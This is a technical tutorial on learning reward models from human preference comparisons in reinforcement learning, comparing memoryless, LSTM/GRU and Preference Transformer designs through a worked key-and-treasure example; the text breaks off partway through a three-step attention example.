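# Transformer and Recurrent Reward Models Learned from Preferences over Behaviour

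## What a reward model learns from comparisons, and when it needs memory

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot or a game-playing program, by trial and error. At each timestep the agent receives a state (a description of its surroundings, such as the position and speed of every joint), takes an action, and receives a reward, which is a single number. The training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the total reward. Somebody has to supply those rewards, but it is unclear what formula would properly reward a robot for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, two examples from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). An agent trained on a rough formula often scores well on it without doing what anyone wanted.

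In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person watches two short stretches of behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learns to produce rewards that agree with such choices. The usual reward model computes each reward from one timestep alone, so it cannot properly account for choices that depend on what happened earlier in the stretch. For such choices, the model needs memory, and the two main ways to supply it are a recurrent network and a transformer.

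### From comparisons to rewards

A segment is a stretch of behaviour of $H$ timesteps, written as a sequence of state-action pairs:

$$\sigma = \big((s_1,a_1),\,(s_2,a_2),\,\dots,\,(s_H,a_H)\big)$$

A person compares two segments, $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$, and gives a preference label $y$. The label is 1 if the person prefers $\sigma^1$, 0 if the person prefers $\sigma^0$, and 0.5 if the two seem equally good. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the segments were video clips one to two seconds long. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average, and between 30 minutes and five hours for a whole task. The researchers left out pairs that contractors said they could not compare.

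Training then has two stages. The first fits the reward model to the labels. In the second, the reward model assigns a reward to each step of the agent's behaviour, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on those rewards. According to the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025), any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can be used. Christiano and colleagues ran both stages at the same time, so the improving agent kept producing new segments for people to judge. Other work uses a fixed set of recorded episodes. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) fit the reward model once, use it to give each step in those episodes a reward (relabelling), and train the agent on the result.

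The first stage needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. The reward model assigns a per-step reward $\hat r(s_t,a_t)$ to every timestep, and the per-step rewards add up to a segment score:

$$S(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \hat r(s_t,a_t)$$

This is an equal-weight sum, since no timestep counts for more than another. The probability that a person prefers $\sigma^1$ is then

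$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{e^{S(\sigma^1)}}{e^{S(\sigma^1)} + e^{S(\sigma^0)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(S(\sigma^1)-S(\sigma^0))}}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.731, and a difference of 3 gives 0.953. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. The labels therefore cannot determine the absolute level of the rewards. If the segments have the same length, adding the same constant to every per-step reward changes both scores equally and leaves every probability unchanged. This is why Christiano and colleagues rescale the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation before training the agent.

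Fitting means minimising the cross-entropy loss. If $p$ stands for the predicted probability that the person prefers $\sigma^1$, the loss for one labelled pair is

$$\ell = -\big[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

The loss is small when the model gives the person's choice a high probability, and it grows without limit as that probability goes to zero. Its slope with respect to the score difference $S(\sigma^1)-S(\sigma^0)$ is $p - y$, so the model changes a lot on pairs it gets badly wrong and hardly at all on pairs it already predicts well. Because the score is an equal-weight sum, the correction is equally strong for every per-step reward in a segment. A single label therefore doesn't show which moment decided the choice, and the model can learn this only from many overlapping pairs.

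People also make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which stops one careless label from producing a very large loss. The formula and the loss have otherwise changed little. *PrefMoE* (2026), a method for noisy labels, starts from the same two equations.

### Markovian and history-dependent rewards

The standard recipe rests on two assumptions, which Kim and colleagues separate clearly. One is the equal-weight sum. The other is that the reward is Markovian, meaning that the per-step reward depends only on the current state and action. A history-dependent reward (papers usually say "non-Markovian") may depend on the earlier steps as well:

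$$\hat r_t = \hat r\big((s_1,a_1),\dots,(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

A model can drop either assumption without the other. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) keeps the equal-weight sum but lets the rewards depend on history. Kim and colleagues drop both assumptions, and give each timestep an importance weight in the segment score.

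Together the two assumptions have a consequence that is easy to overlook. If $n(s,a)$ is the number of times a state-action pair occurs in a segment, the segment score is just

$$S(\sigma) = \sum_{(s,a)} n(s,a)\,\hat r(s,a)$$

The score depends on what the segment contains and how often, so shuffling the steps doesn't change it. This matters in practice only if people's choices depend on order, which they might for two quite different reasons.

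### Why a judgement can depend on history

A reward model may also need memory simply because the recorded state leaves out something relevant to the task. A single frame of a video game does not show which way a ball is moving, so for Atari games Christiano and colleagues computed the reward from the preceding four observations. In a footnote, they suggested a recurrent network for the general case in which the agent observes only part of its environment. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) adds an LSTM (a common type of recurrent network) when the observations are images.

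Early and colleagues isolated the effect with two toy problems. In both, a switch determines whether a number counts towards the total, and the problems differ only in what each step records. A memoryless model learns the rewards well when each step records the switch's position. It fails when each step records only whether someone pressed the switch, because working out the position then requires all the presses so far.

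Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) gave theoretical support for this in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, which proved that there are orderings over trajectories that no Markovian reward can express. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that this result concerns rewards defined on the environment's own state space. Adding the missing fact to the state may remove the difficulty. Someone who knows which fact is missing and can measure it should probably record it and keep the simpler model. A model with memory is worth using when nobody can list the missing facts in advance. Early and colleagues mention gymnastics and aerobatics, where a judge recognises the end of a manoeuvre on sight but would struggle to define it.

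The other reason is that people watch a segment from beginning to end, and what they have already seen can affect how they judge what they see next. The most direct evidence comes from *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), in which 21 people judged whether an agent gathering apples on a small grid was behaving "respectfully" towards its neighbours. Their explanations drew on 12 criteria, including whether the agent picked up garbage before eating apples and whether the other agent had intruded first, which some people accepted as an excuse for intruding. Neither is fully visible in a single timestep. Most of the criteria don't need memory, though. The most common one, whether the agent stays in its own quadrant, is visible at every step, and the time it spends in other agents' quadrants is a count that an equal-weight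 sum can handle. The participants also judged one trajectory at a time and explained their judgments in words, so the study shows that people use order, but not how often order would decide a comparison between two clips.

Psychologists have documented a more general effect, the peak-end rule: people judge a past experience largely by its most intense moment and its last one. *When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (1993) describes an early experiment in which people rated short, plotless films continuously as they watched. A weighted average of the peak and final ratings predicted their overall verdicts well, and the films' length added nothing to the prediction. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis of 174 effect sizes, found a large peak-end effect (a correlation of 0.581), but the plain average over the whole experience had a comparable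 effect. An equal-weight sum is therefore a better model of human judgement than the peak-end rule alone would suggest. The rule is also mainly evidence against equal weights, since each moment's reward could be Markovian even if the person added the moments up unevenly.

Early and colleagues write the reward as $R(s_t,a_t,h_{t+1})$, where $h$ is a running summary that each step updates from the state, the action and the previous summary. The summary may represent a fact about the world or something in the viewer's mind, and the mathematics of fitting the reward is the same whichever it represents. The summary must not influence what happens next in the environment, which rules out many problems with hidden information. What the summary represents does affect what one should want from the agent. If $h$ captures a viewer's bias towards endings, an agent that maximises the learned reward will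 learn to stage good endings, and Early and colleagues leave open whether it should.

Memory does not obviously fix the mismatch that arises when people judge a segment by what they expect to happen next. If two segments have equal total reward, a person may still prefer the one that ends in a more promising position, a point that *SP3O* (2026) takes from earlier work by Knox and colleagues. Reading more of the past does not by itself enable a reward model to represent that expectation.

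### The key and the treasure

A small example, adapted from one of the test tasks of Early and colleagues, shows the failure precisely. An agent must visit a key zone before a treasure zone gives any reward, but the recorded state contains only the agent's position. The agent walks in one direction round a loop, from the key zone through a passage to the treasure zone, then along a return path to the key zone. Each step in the treasure zone gives a reward of 1 if the agent has the key and 0 if it does not. Both segments below begin without the key.

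| Timestep | Key-first segment | True reward | Treasure-first segment | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | key zone, walk | 0 | treasure zone, wait | 0 |
| 2 | passage, walk | 0 | treasure zone, wait | 0 |
| 3 | treasure zone, wait | 1 | treasure zone, walk | 0 |
| 4 | treasure zone, wait | 1 | return path, walk | 0 |
| 5 | treasure zone, walk | 1 | key zone, walk | 0 |
| 6 | return path, walk | 0 | passage, walk | 0 |

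The two segments contain the same state-action pairs, the same number of times each, so every Markovian reward gives them equal scores. Anyone who understands the task prefers the key-first segment, but the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$, whichever label the person gives.

Collecting more labels of this kind would not help, because the score difference is zero for every setting of the network's parameters and the pair therefore produces no gradient. Other pairs will still affect training. Segments that pass through both zones will tend to be preferred to segments that pass through neither, so a memoryless model would probably learn to reward both zones. An agent could then collect reward by waiting in the treasure zone without fetching the key.

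A history-dependent reward can match the table, with scores of 3 and 0. The probability of the correct choice is then

$$\frac{e^3}{e^3+e^0} = \frac{20.09}{21.09} = 0.953$$

and the loss is $-\log 0.953 = 0.049$.

In the full version of the task, Early and colleagues found that a memoryless model predicted a trajectory's total reward with a mean squared error of 7.764, compared with 0.391 for their best all-round LSTM model. A program labelled each trajectory with its total reward, which is far more informative than a preference label. The gap therefore shows how much prediction error the lack of memory adds, but it is little evidence of how easily a model could learn the key rule from comparisons.

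Like the reward model, the agent needs memory. Even if every reward is correct, a policy that receives only the current position cannot act differently depending on whether the agent already has the key. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) points out more generally that when trajectory scores do not decompose into per-step terms, the best policy may depend on history.

### A first check before adding memory

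The example suggests that, before building a model with memory, one should find pairs of segments with nearly the same contents in a different order and check whether people consistently prefer one of them. Exact matches will be rare when states are continuous, so one has to group similar states into bins and compare the counts. If the data contain too few such pairs, it is worth collecting more and asking several people about each, because one label is not enough to tell a preference about order from a random choice. If people split evenly, a prediction of 0.5 is correct, and the memoryless model is no less accurate for ignoring order. For a trial run without people, the labels can come from a scripted teacher programmed with the required order. *RLAF* (2025) similarly ranks segments with a finite automaton, a simple machine that tracks which stage of a task the agent has reached.

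The next step is still to fit a memoryless model as the baseline and compare its loss with that of a history-dependent model on held-out pairs. A model that always predicts 0.5 has a loss of 0.693. Pairs that people judged equal should be counted separately, because no model can get below 0.693 on them, and many ties will make a good model look poor.

When Kim and colleagues trained agents from human preferences, the memoryless baseline reward model performed much worse than the Preference Transformer on most of their maze tasks. But it did better on one version of a robot-arm lifting task, with a success rate of 91.00% against 86.75%.

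### Two kinds of memory

If the check shows that the reward model needs memory, the two designs supply it differently. A recurrent network, usually an LSTM or the slightly simpler GRU, reads the segment one step at a time and compresses what it has read into a fixed-size vector, the hidden state. In the loop example, training would have to produce a hidden state that changes when the agent enters the key zone and stays changed until it reaches the treasure. A transformer computes each reward directly from the current and earlier steps within a window of limited length, so it can still use the uncompressed record of the key zone visit when the agent is in the treasure zone, as long as the visit falls inside the window. A recurrent network has no such cut-off, but its hidden state may have lost the information by the time it is needed.

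## Building and training a recurrent reward model

At each timestep, a recurrent reward model encodes the current state and action, updates its hidden state, and computes a reward. The segment score and the preference loss are the same as for a memoryless model. The most thoroughly documented design is the LSTM of Early and colleagues, but they fitted it to numerical returns, so most of the evidence about it concerns an easier problem than learning from preference labels.

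### Encoding each step and updating the hidden state

The encoder is a small ordinary network $\phi$ that turns each state-action pair into a vector of features:

$$x_t = \phi(s_t,a_t)$$

In Early and colleagues' navigation tasks, the feature extractor has three layers and produces 32 features. For the key-and-treasure loop, the useful features would be whether the agent is in the key zone and whether it is in the treasure zone.

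An LSTM combines these features with two vectors from the previous step, the hidden state $h_{t-1}$ and a cell memory $c_{t-1}$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \operatorname{sigmoid}(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)\\
i_t &= \operatorname{sigmoid}(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)\\
o_t &= \operatorname{sigmoid}(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)\\
\tilde c_t &= \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c)\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t\\
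h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

Training sets the matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vectors $b$, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The first three lines compute gates, whose entries lie between 0 and 1. The forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old cell memory stays, so a value of 1 keeps all of it. The input gate $i_t$ controls how much of the candidate $\tilde c_t$ enters the memory, and the output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the memory appears in the hidden state. Because the gates depend on the current input, the network can learn to write to memory at some steps and leave it unchanged at others. The cell memory and hidden state start each segment at a fixed value, usually zero.

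The GRU is a lighter version. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, write its update in a form equivalent to this one:

$$
\begin{aligned}
q_t &= \operatorname{sigmoid}(W_q x_t + U_q h_{t-1} + b_q)\\
z_t &= \operatorname{sigmoid}(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z)\\
\tilde h_t &= \tanh\big(W x_t + U(q_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b\big)\\
h_t &= (1-z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t
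\end{aligned}
$$

The reset gate $q_t$ controls how much of the old hidden state goes into the candidate $\tilde h_t$. The update gate $z_t$ controls how much of the candidate replaces the old state. Unlike the LSTM, the GRU has no separate cell memory or output gate, and its update gate replaces both the forget gate and the input gate. It therefore has three sets of weights where the LSTM has four. With 32 features and a hidden state of two entries, the GRU has 210 trainable parameters and the LSTM has 280.

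A GRU's shared gate erases the old value in the same proportion as it writes the new one, so each entry is a weighted average of its old value and a number between -1 and 1, and can never leave that range. An LSTM can hold both of its gates near 1 and add to its cell memory at every step, which gives it a simple way to count. In theory, then, a GRU should be enough when the missing fact is true or false, such as whether the agent has the key. An LSTM seems safer when the reward depends on how long something lasted.

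### A hand-built cell for the key and the treasure

One memory number is enough for the loop example. Let $k_t$ be 1 when the agent is in the key zone and 0 otherwise, and let $\tau_t$ do the same for the treasure zone. The memory $m_t$ starts at 0, goes to 1 at the key, and stays there:

$$m_t = (1-k_t)\,m_{t-1} + k_t, \qquad \hat r_t = \max(0,\ \tau_t + m_t - 1)$$

This is a GRU whose update gate equals $k_t$ and whose candidate is always 1. An LSTM does the same with an input gate of $k_t$ and a forget gate of $1-k_t$. Applied to the two segments, the cell gives:

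| Timestep | Key-first segment | $m_t$ | $\hat r_t$ | Treasure-first segment | $m_t$ | $\hat r_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | key zone | 1 | 0 | treasure zone | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | passage | 1 | 0 | treasure zone | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | treasure zone | 1 | 1 | treasure zone | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | treasure zone | 1 | 1 | return path | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | treasure zone | 1 | 1 | key zone | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | return path | 1 | 0 | passage | 1 | 0 |

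The scores are 3 and 0, the same as the true totals. A trained cell can only approximate this, because a sigmoid never reaches exactly 0 or 1, so the memory fades over many steps.

The readout uses $\max(0,\cdot)$ because the reward depends on two facts jointly. A weighted sum of the inputs cannot give 1 for the key and treasure together and 0 for the key alone, the treasure alone and neither. It could still fit the label. Suppose it gave 0.75 for every step at which the agent has the key. The key-first segment would score 4.5 and the treasure-first segment 1.5, so the difference would again be 3, with the same probability and the same loss. An agent trained on that reward would fetch the key but gain nothing by going on to the treasure.

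Memory lets the model represent the right reward, but even with a more flexible readout it could still learn the same wrong reward if all the training pairs looked like this one. To rule that out, the data must include pairs in which the agent has the key throughout both segments but visits the treasure in only one.

### Reading a reward from the hidden state

Early and colleagues tried three readouts, each of which uses a small "head" network. The oldest, the difference readout, applies the head only to the final hidden state and trains it to predict the return of the whole trajectory. To get per-step rewards afterwards, one applies the head to every hidden state along the way and takes the differences between successive predictions:

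$$\hat r_t = \hat G_t - \hat G_{t-1}, \qquad \hat G_t = \operatorname{head}(h_t), \qquad \hat G_0 = 0$$

The differences add up to the final prediction, as they should, but the individual rewards are not trained directly. In the navigation tasks every trajectory had 100 steps, so the loss depended only on the head's output at step 100. The reward at step 40, for example, depends on the head's outputs at steps 39 and 40.

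Taking differences of an LSTM's predictions goes back to *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018), a method for agents that receive their reward only at the end of an episode and so cannot easily work out which action led to it. An LSTM predicts the final return at every timestep, and each step receives the change in the prediction as its reward. Unlike the difference readout of Early and colleagues, RUDDER also trains the intermediate predictions. It adds a correction at the end of the episode so that the new rewards sum to the true return, which guarantees that the best policies stay the same. On 52 Atari games, adding RUDDER to a standard algorithm made learning faster on 32 and gave a higher final score on 29, with the clearest gains where rewards were long delayed.

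RUDDER would also move the reward in the loop example. If the agent nearly always walks on to the treasure after fetching the key, the expected return jumps at the key, so most of the reward goes there. The agent then no longer has to wait for feedback. However, a reward model is normally meant to capture what the person watching values, and that person may care about the treasure and see the key only as a precondition. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also warn that their LSTM has trouble with very long sequences and may produce spurious rewards.

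The LSTM that RUDDER used for its artificial test tasks had no forget or output gates, so nothing the network wrote to memory could decay. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026), which uses RUDDER as a baseline, keeps that simplification. Other successors dropped the LSTM. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes a line of work that directly fits a reward to each state-action pair so that the rewards' sum matches the return.

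The second readout of Early and colleagues, the direct readout, makes the same move but keeps the memory. The head's output at each step is the reward itself, and the model sums these outputs to get the return:

$$\hat r_t = \operatorname{head}(h_t), \qquad S(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{H}\hat r_t$$

Every per-step reward is now used in training, but the hidden state must still carry two kinds of information because it is the head's only source. In the loop example, these are $m_t$, which must persist, and $\tau_t$, which must change as soon as the agent moves.

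Their third readout adds a skip connection, a direct path from the encoder to the head:

$$\hat r_t = \operatorname{head}\big([h_t;\,x_t]\big)$$

The brackets mean the two vectors are joined end to end. The head gets $\tau_t$ directly from the current features, so the hidden state needs to keep only $m_t$.

In the loop example, the skip connection means the hidden state has to carry one fewer number. The reduction is much larger in a modified version of Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft must land on a pad, stay there for 50 timesteps, then take off and hover. The reward depends on the craft's position, speed, tilt, rotation and leg contact, and on the time already spent on the pad. Early and colleagues used a hidden state of only two numbers, so without the skip connection all of this information had to pass through them. With it, the head also received 64 features of the current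 step.

They gave the hidden state two entries because they knew in advance that two could hold the missing history, and because two are easy to plot. This choice probably makes the skip connection look more useful than it would with a wider hidden state, which would have had room for both the history and the information the skip connection carries. Still, the skip connection takes little compute, and leaving it out has no obvious benefit.

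### How well the rewards come back

Early and colleagues tested the readouts on Lunar Lander and on four navigation tasks in which the recorded state contains only the agent's position. Each navigation task has a treasure zone:

- In Timer, the treasure costs the agent 1 per step for the first 50 steps and pays 1 per step afterwards.
- In Moving, the treasure zone slides from side to side.
- Key is the full version of the loop example.
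- In Charger, the treasure pays more the longer the agent has spent in a charging zone, up to a limit.

The dataset for each navigation task contains 5,000 trajectories of random movement, with a limit on how many could have the same kind of outcome. In Key, for example, half of the trajectories reach the treasure with the key. Random flight almost never lands on a pad, so the 9,762 Lunar Lander trajectories came from agents trained on the true reward. Both procedures rely on knowing the hidden rule, so balanced data will be harder to collect for someone who needs a reward model because nobody can write the rule down.

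Each model was trained ten times on the returns by minimising squared error. The table gives the mean squared errors on held-out trajectories for Key and for a toy problem called Dial. In Dial, each step turns a dial by some amount, and the reward is the dial's reading multiplied by a second number.

| Reward model | Key, return | Key, per-step reward | Dial, return | Dial, per-step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
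| Memoryless network | 7.764 | 0.011 | 5.489 | 0.954 |
| LSTM, difference readout | 0.360 | 0.010 | 0.434 | 0.244 |
| LSTM, direct readout | 0.488 | 0.002 | 0.111 | 0.026 |
| LSTM, skip connection | 0.391 | 0.001 | 0.121 | 0.022 |

On Key, the difference readout predicts returns slightly better than the other two LSTMs, but the margin is within the noise. Its per-step rewards, however, are about as wrong as those of the memoryless network, whose return error is more than 20 times larger. A low loss on held-out labels therefore doesn't prove that the per-step rewards are good, and the agent trains on those rewards. Across the five tasks, the skip-connection model was the best on average for both returns and rewards.

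On Lunar Lander, about half of the training runs for each LSTM got stuck at a poor solution. Early and colleagues report results from only the best five of ten runs, chosen by per-step reward error, which one can compute only when the true reward is known. Most of the stuck runs also had noticeably higher return error, so in practice one could train several models and discard those with unusually high loss on held-out labels.

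To imitate careless labelling, the researchers also swapped the return labels of some trajectories at random. On the navigation tasks, the skip-connection model did as badly as the memoryless network with perfect labels only after they swapped at least 30% of the labels. The exception was the per-step rewards in Timer, where the effect of noise was erratic. This is encouraging, but misjudging a close comparison is a different kind of error from giving a trajectory a random number.

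### Changing the loss for preferences

If $G(\sigma)$ is the return label, the models of Early and colleagues minimise

$$\big(G(\sigma) - S(\sigma)\big)^2$$

Preference labels do not include $G(\sigma)$, so the network learns from comparisons between segments. It scores both segments in a pair with the same weights, resetting its hidden state before each one. The two scores are then used in the same Bradley-Terry probability $p$ and cross-entropy loss as in a memoryless model.

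The encoder, the recurrent cell and the head do not have to change. As before, the correction to each per-step reward is $p-y$ in $\sigma^1$ and the opposite in $\sigma^0$. In a recurrent model, this correction also travels backwards through the hidden states, rather than stopping at that step's state and action as it does in a memoryless model. The correction at the treasure steps therefore reaches the gates at the key zone, so the model can learn to store the visit to the key.

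Early and colleagues divided the Lunar Lander returns by 100 because large targets would have produced extremely large gradients. The preference loss avoids this problem because $p-y$ always lies between -1 and 1.

In most other respects the problem gets harder, because a preference label carries less information than a return. Many per-step reward functions fit the same choices, including the one that rewards just holding the key. The reward errors in the table are therefore best read as a measure of what the architecture can do with labels as informative as returns. Early and colleagues left pairwise comparisons to future work.

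A year later, Kim and colleagues rebuilt the skip-connection LSTM with twice the hidden dimensions as a baseline for the Preference Transformer. They trained it on pairwise human choices, summing its predicted rewards with equal weight. It did better than the memoryless model on some tasks and worse on others. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* also trains a recurrent model with the pairwise loss, using an LSTM that processes images and passes its final output to an ordinary reward network.

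### Giving the agent the hidden state

The agent in the loop example also needs to know whether it has the key. The reward model already tracks this, so Early and colleagues use it to provide both the reward and extra state information while the agent trains. At every step, the LSTM takes in the state and action and updates its hidden state. The agent then receives the reward and an enlarged state, which is the original state with the hidden state appended. The hidden state resets at the start of each episode. If it contains everything relevant from the past, the rewards are Markovian in the enlarged state, and the agent can be trained with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

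Agents trained on the true reward but without hidden state did poorly on all five tasks. Among the learned models, the skip-connection LSTM produced the best agents. On Timer and Lunar Lander, they outperformed agents that had both the true reward and the true hidden information. Within Lunar Lander, the LSTMs differed most on hovering, where agents with the skip-connection model reached a return of around 200 and agents with the other two almost never got above zero.

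Early and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the surprising result that their learned reward beat the true one. The learned reward was higher in the upper half of the hover zone, where the craft is less likely to drop out by accident, so it happened to be a better training signal. This was as much luck as design, because an error in the reward could equally well have pushed the agent the other way.

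Kim and colleagues tried giving the agent a much more limited form of history, the reward predicted for the previous step, as an extra input. Average scores fell. With the LSTM reward model, they dropped from 24.29 to 19.96 on the maze tasks and from 70.98 to 51.92 on the locomotion tasks. Kim and colleagues suspect the learning algorithm, whose settings had been tuned for agents without history, but the choice of input may be equally responsible. In the loop example, the previous reward is 0 all the way from the key to the treasure, whether or not the agent has the key, so it would not help the agent. The result is therefore weak evidence against passing the hidden state itself to the agent.

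An LSTM's next hidden state depends on its cell memory as well as its current hidden state, so it may be safer to pass on both vectors (a GRU has only one). If the policy takes the hidden state as an input, the recurrent part of the reward model has to keep running after training. Giving the policy its own recurrent network avoids this, but then the agent has to learn from scratch what the reward model already tracks.

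### Recurrent models of preference since 2024

Few people have built on this design recently. The most similar LSTM from the past three years, in *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints* (2024), reads each trajectory in both directions, compresses it into one vector, and combines that vector with the person's choice to predict which preferences the person holds. It does not produce per-step rewards, so it could not train an agent in the usual way.

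GRU examples are even rarer, and no GRU reward model trained on pairwise preferences seems to have been published. The most similar models score robot navigation. *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (2025) fits a four-layer GRU to numerical ratings of whole trajectories and uses only the last step's output. *Online Context Learning for Socially Compliant Navigation* (2024) uses a GRU to classify short stretches of robot motion as social or non-social, and adds the result to the value that the robot maximises. Either network could easily be trained with the pairwise loss, but getting per-step rewards from the first would require the difference readout, which has the weakness that Early and colleagues found.

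The reasons to use a GRU are therefore its equations and its record as a memory for agents. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison in which the GRU was the best of several memory designs. They also found that a GRU with random, untrained weights often works as well as a trained one, as long as the layers that read its hidden state are trained. Leaving the GRU untrained cut the trainable parameters in one of their agents by 70%. An untrained GRU could suit a reward model, which usually has few labels to learn from, but nobody seems to have tried it. They also mention earlier agents with untrained recurrent networks that failed at counting tasks, so the approach might work poorly for a reward like the one in Charger.

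In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) give a theoretical analysis of a method that calculates the missing information instead of learning a hidden state. They first fit a model of the environment, then use it to update a belief, meaning a probability for each possible true state, after every observation. The reward is an average over those states, and they fit the Bradley-Terry model as before. In the loop example, the belief would be the probability that the agent has the key.

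Part of their error bound shrinks as people label more comparisons, but the part that comes from mistakes in the environment model does not. A learned hidden state needs no environment model, but it has no comparable guarantee. The belief also covers only facts about the environment. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (2024) treats the case in which the unobserved state is in the person giving the feedback.

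Newer history-dependent reward models for control tasks tend to use transformers. *PrefMMT* (2024), a typical example, computes each reward from a sliding window of past steps and carries no hidden state.

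## Building and training a Preference Transformer

Later transformer reward models for control tasks usually extend the Preference Transformer of Kim and colleagues or use it as a baseline. It has two parts. A causal transformer reads the segment and produces one vector per timestep, which can draw on everything up to that step. A final attention layer then computes a per-step reward and an importance weight from these vectors, and the segment score is the weighted sum:

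$$S(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\,\hat r_t$$

The score enters the same Bradley-Terry probability and cross-entropy loss as before.

### Turning a segment into tokens

A transformer takes in a list of vectors called tokens. The Preference Transformer makes two tokens per timestep, one from the state and one from the action, so a segment of $H$ steps becomes $2H$ tokens in the order $s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2$ and so on. Each state or action goes through a linear layer and then layer normalisation, which gives the entries of a vector a standard mean and spread:

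$$e^s_t = \operatorname{LayerNorm}(W_s s_t + b_s) + p_t, \qquad e^a_t = \operatorname{LayerNorm}(W_a a_t + b_a) + p_t$$

The vector $p_t$ is a position embedding. Without it, attention (the operation that combines tokens) could barely distinguish early steps from late ones. Training produces a separate vector for each timestep, and the state and action at that timestep share it.

A model that learns position embeddings from segments of 100 steps has no trained embedding for step 101. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that labelling a whole trajectory at once fails for this reason. Relabelling therefore uses a sliding window as long as the training segments.

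### Attention and the causal mask

An attention layer multiplies each token's vector $u_i$ by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q u_i, \qquad k_i = W_K u_i, \qquad v_i = W_V u_i$$

The dot product of query $i$ and key $j$ determines how much of value $j$ goes into the output at position $i$. The softmax function turns these dot products into positive shares that add up to 1:

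$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j}}{\sum_{l} e^{q_i\cdot k_l}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j$$

The causal mask sets the dot product to minus infinity wherever $j$ comes later than $i$. This makes the share exactly 0, so the output at each position depends only on that position and earlier ones. A transformer layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. It then applies a small feed-forward network at every position.

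The loop with the key and the treasure shows how this replaces a recurrent memory. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose there is one token per timestep. Suppose also that training has made the dot product 5 whenever the key belongs to a key-zone step and 0 otherwise, and that the value is 1 for a key-zone step and 0 elsewhere. In the key-first segment, the first treasure step can draw on three tokens, one of which is the key zone, so the output is

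$$\frac{e^5}{e^5+2} = \frac{148.4}{150.4} = 0.987$$

The next two treasure steps get 0.980 and 0.974. In the treasure-first segment, the agent reaches the key zone only after leaving the treasure, so the mask excludes the key zone at all three treasure steps and the output is 0. The feed-forward network can combine this output with the current position, as the readout of the hand-built recurrent cell did. The rewards total 0 in the treasure-first segment and 2.94 in the other.

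The three outputs fall slightly because attention is divided among more and more steps. With 99 other steps, the key zone's share would be only 0.600. A dot product of 10 would bring it back to 0.996, so attention can reach across 100 steps with almost no loss if training makes the match strong enough.

The causal transformer produces one output per token, but the next layer takes one vector $x_t$ per timestep. The output at the action token is the natural choice for $x_t$, because the state token comes first and its output cannot depend on the action.

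### The preference attention layer

The last layer is another attention layer with two changes. The value is a single number instead of a vector, and Kim and colleagues use that number as the per-step reward $\hat r_t$. The layer also has no causal mask, so every position can draw on the entire segment. Its output at position $i$ is an average of all the rewards, weighted by row $i$ of the attention matrix:

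$$z_i = \sum_{t=1}^{H} a_{it}\,\hat r_t$$

The segment score is the mean of these outputs. Swapping the order of the two sums gives the importance weight:

$$S(\sigma) = \frac1H\sum_{i=1}^{H} z_i = \sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big(\underbrace{\frac1H\sum_{i=1}^{H} a_{it}}_{w_t}\Big)\hat r_t$$

The importance weight of step $t$ is therefore the average of column $t$ of the attention matrix, rather than a direct output of the network.

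The reward $\hat r_t$ depends only on steps 1 to $t$, because it is a linear function of $x_t$, which the causal transformer computes from those steps. An agent that learns while it acts needs this, since the later steps haven't happened yet. The weight, however, depends on the whole segment, which makes sense if a person chooses after watching both clips to the end. For example, a stumble might deserve more weight if the robot then falls than if it recovers.

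### A three-step example

Take a segment of three steps with the attention matrix

$$
\begin{pmatrix}
0.2 & 0.2 & 0.6\\
0.1 & 0.3 & 0.6\\
0.3 & 0.1 & 0.6
\end{pmatrix}
$$

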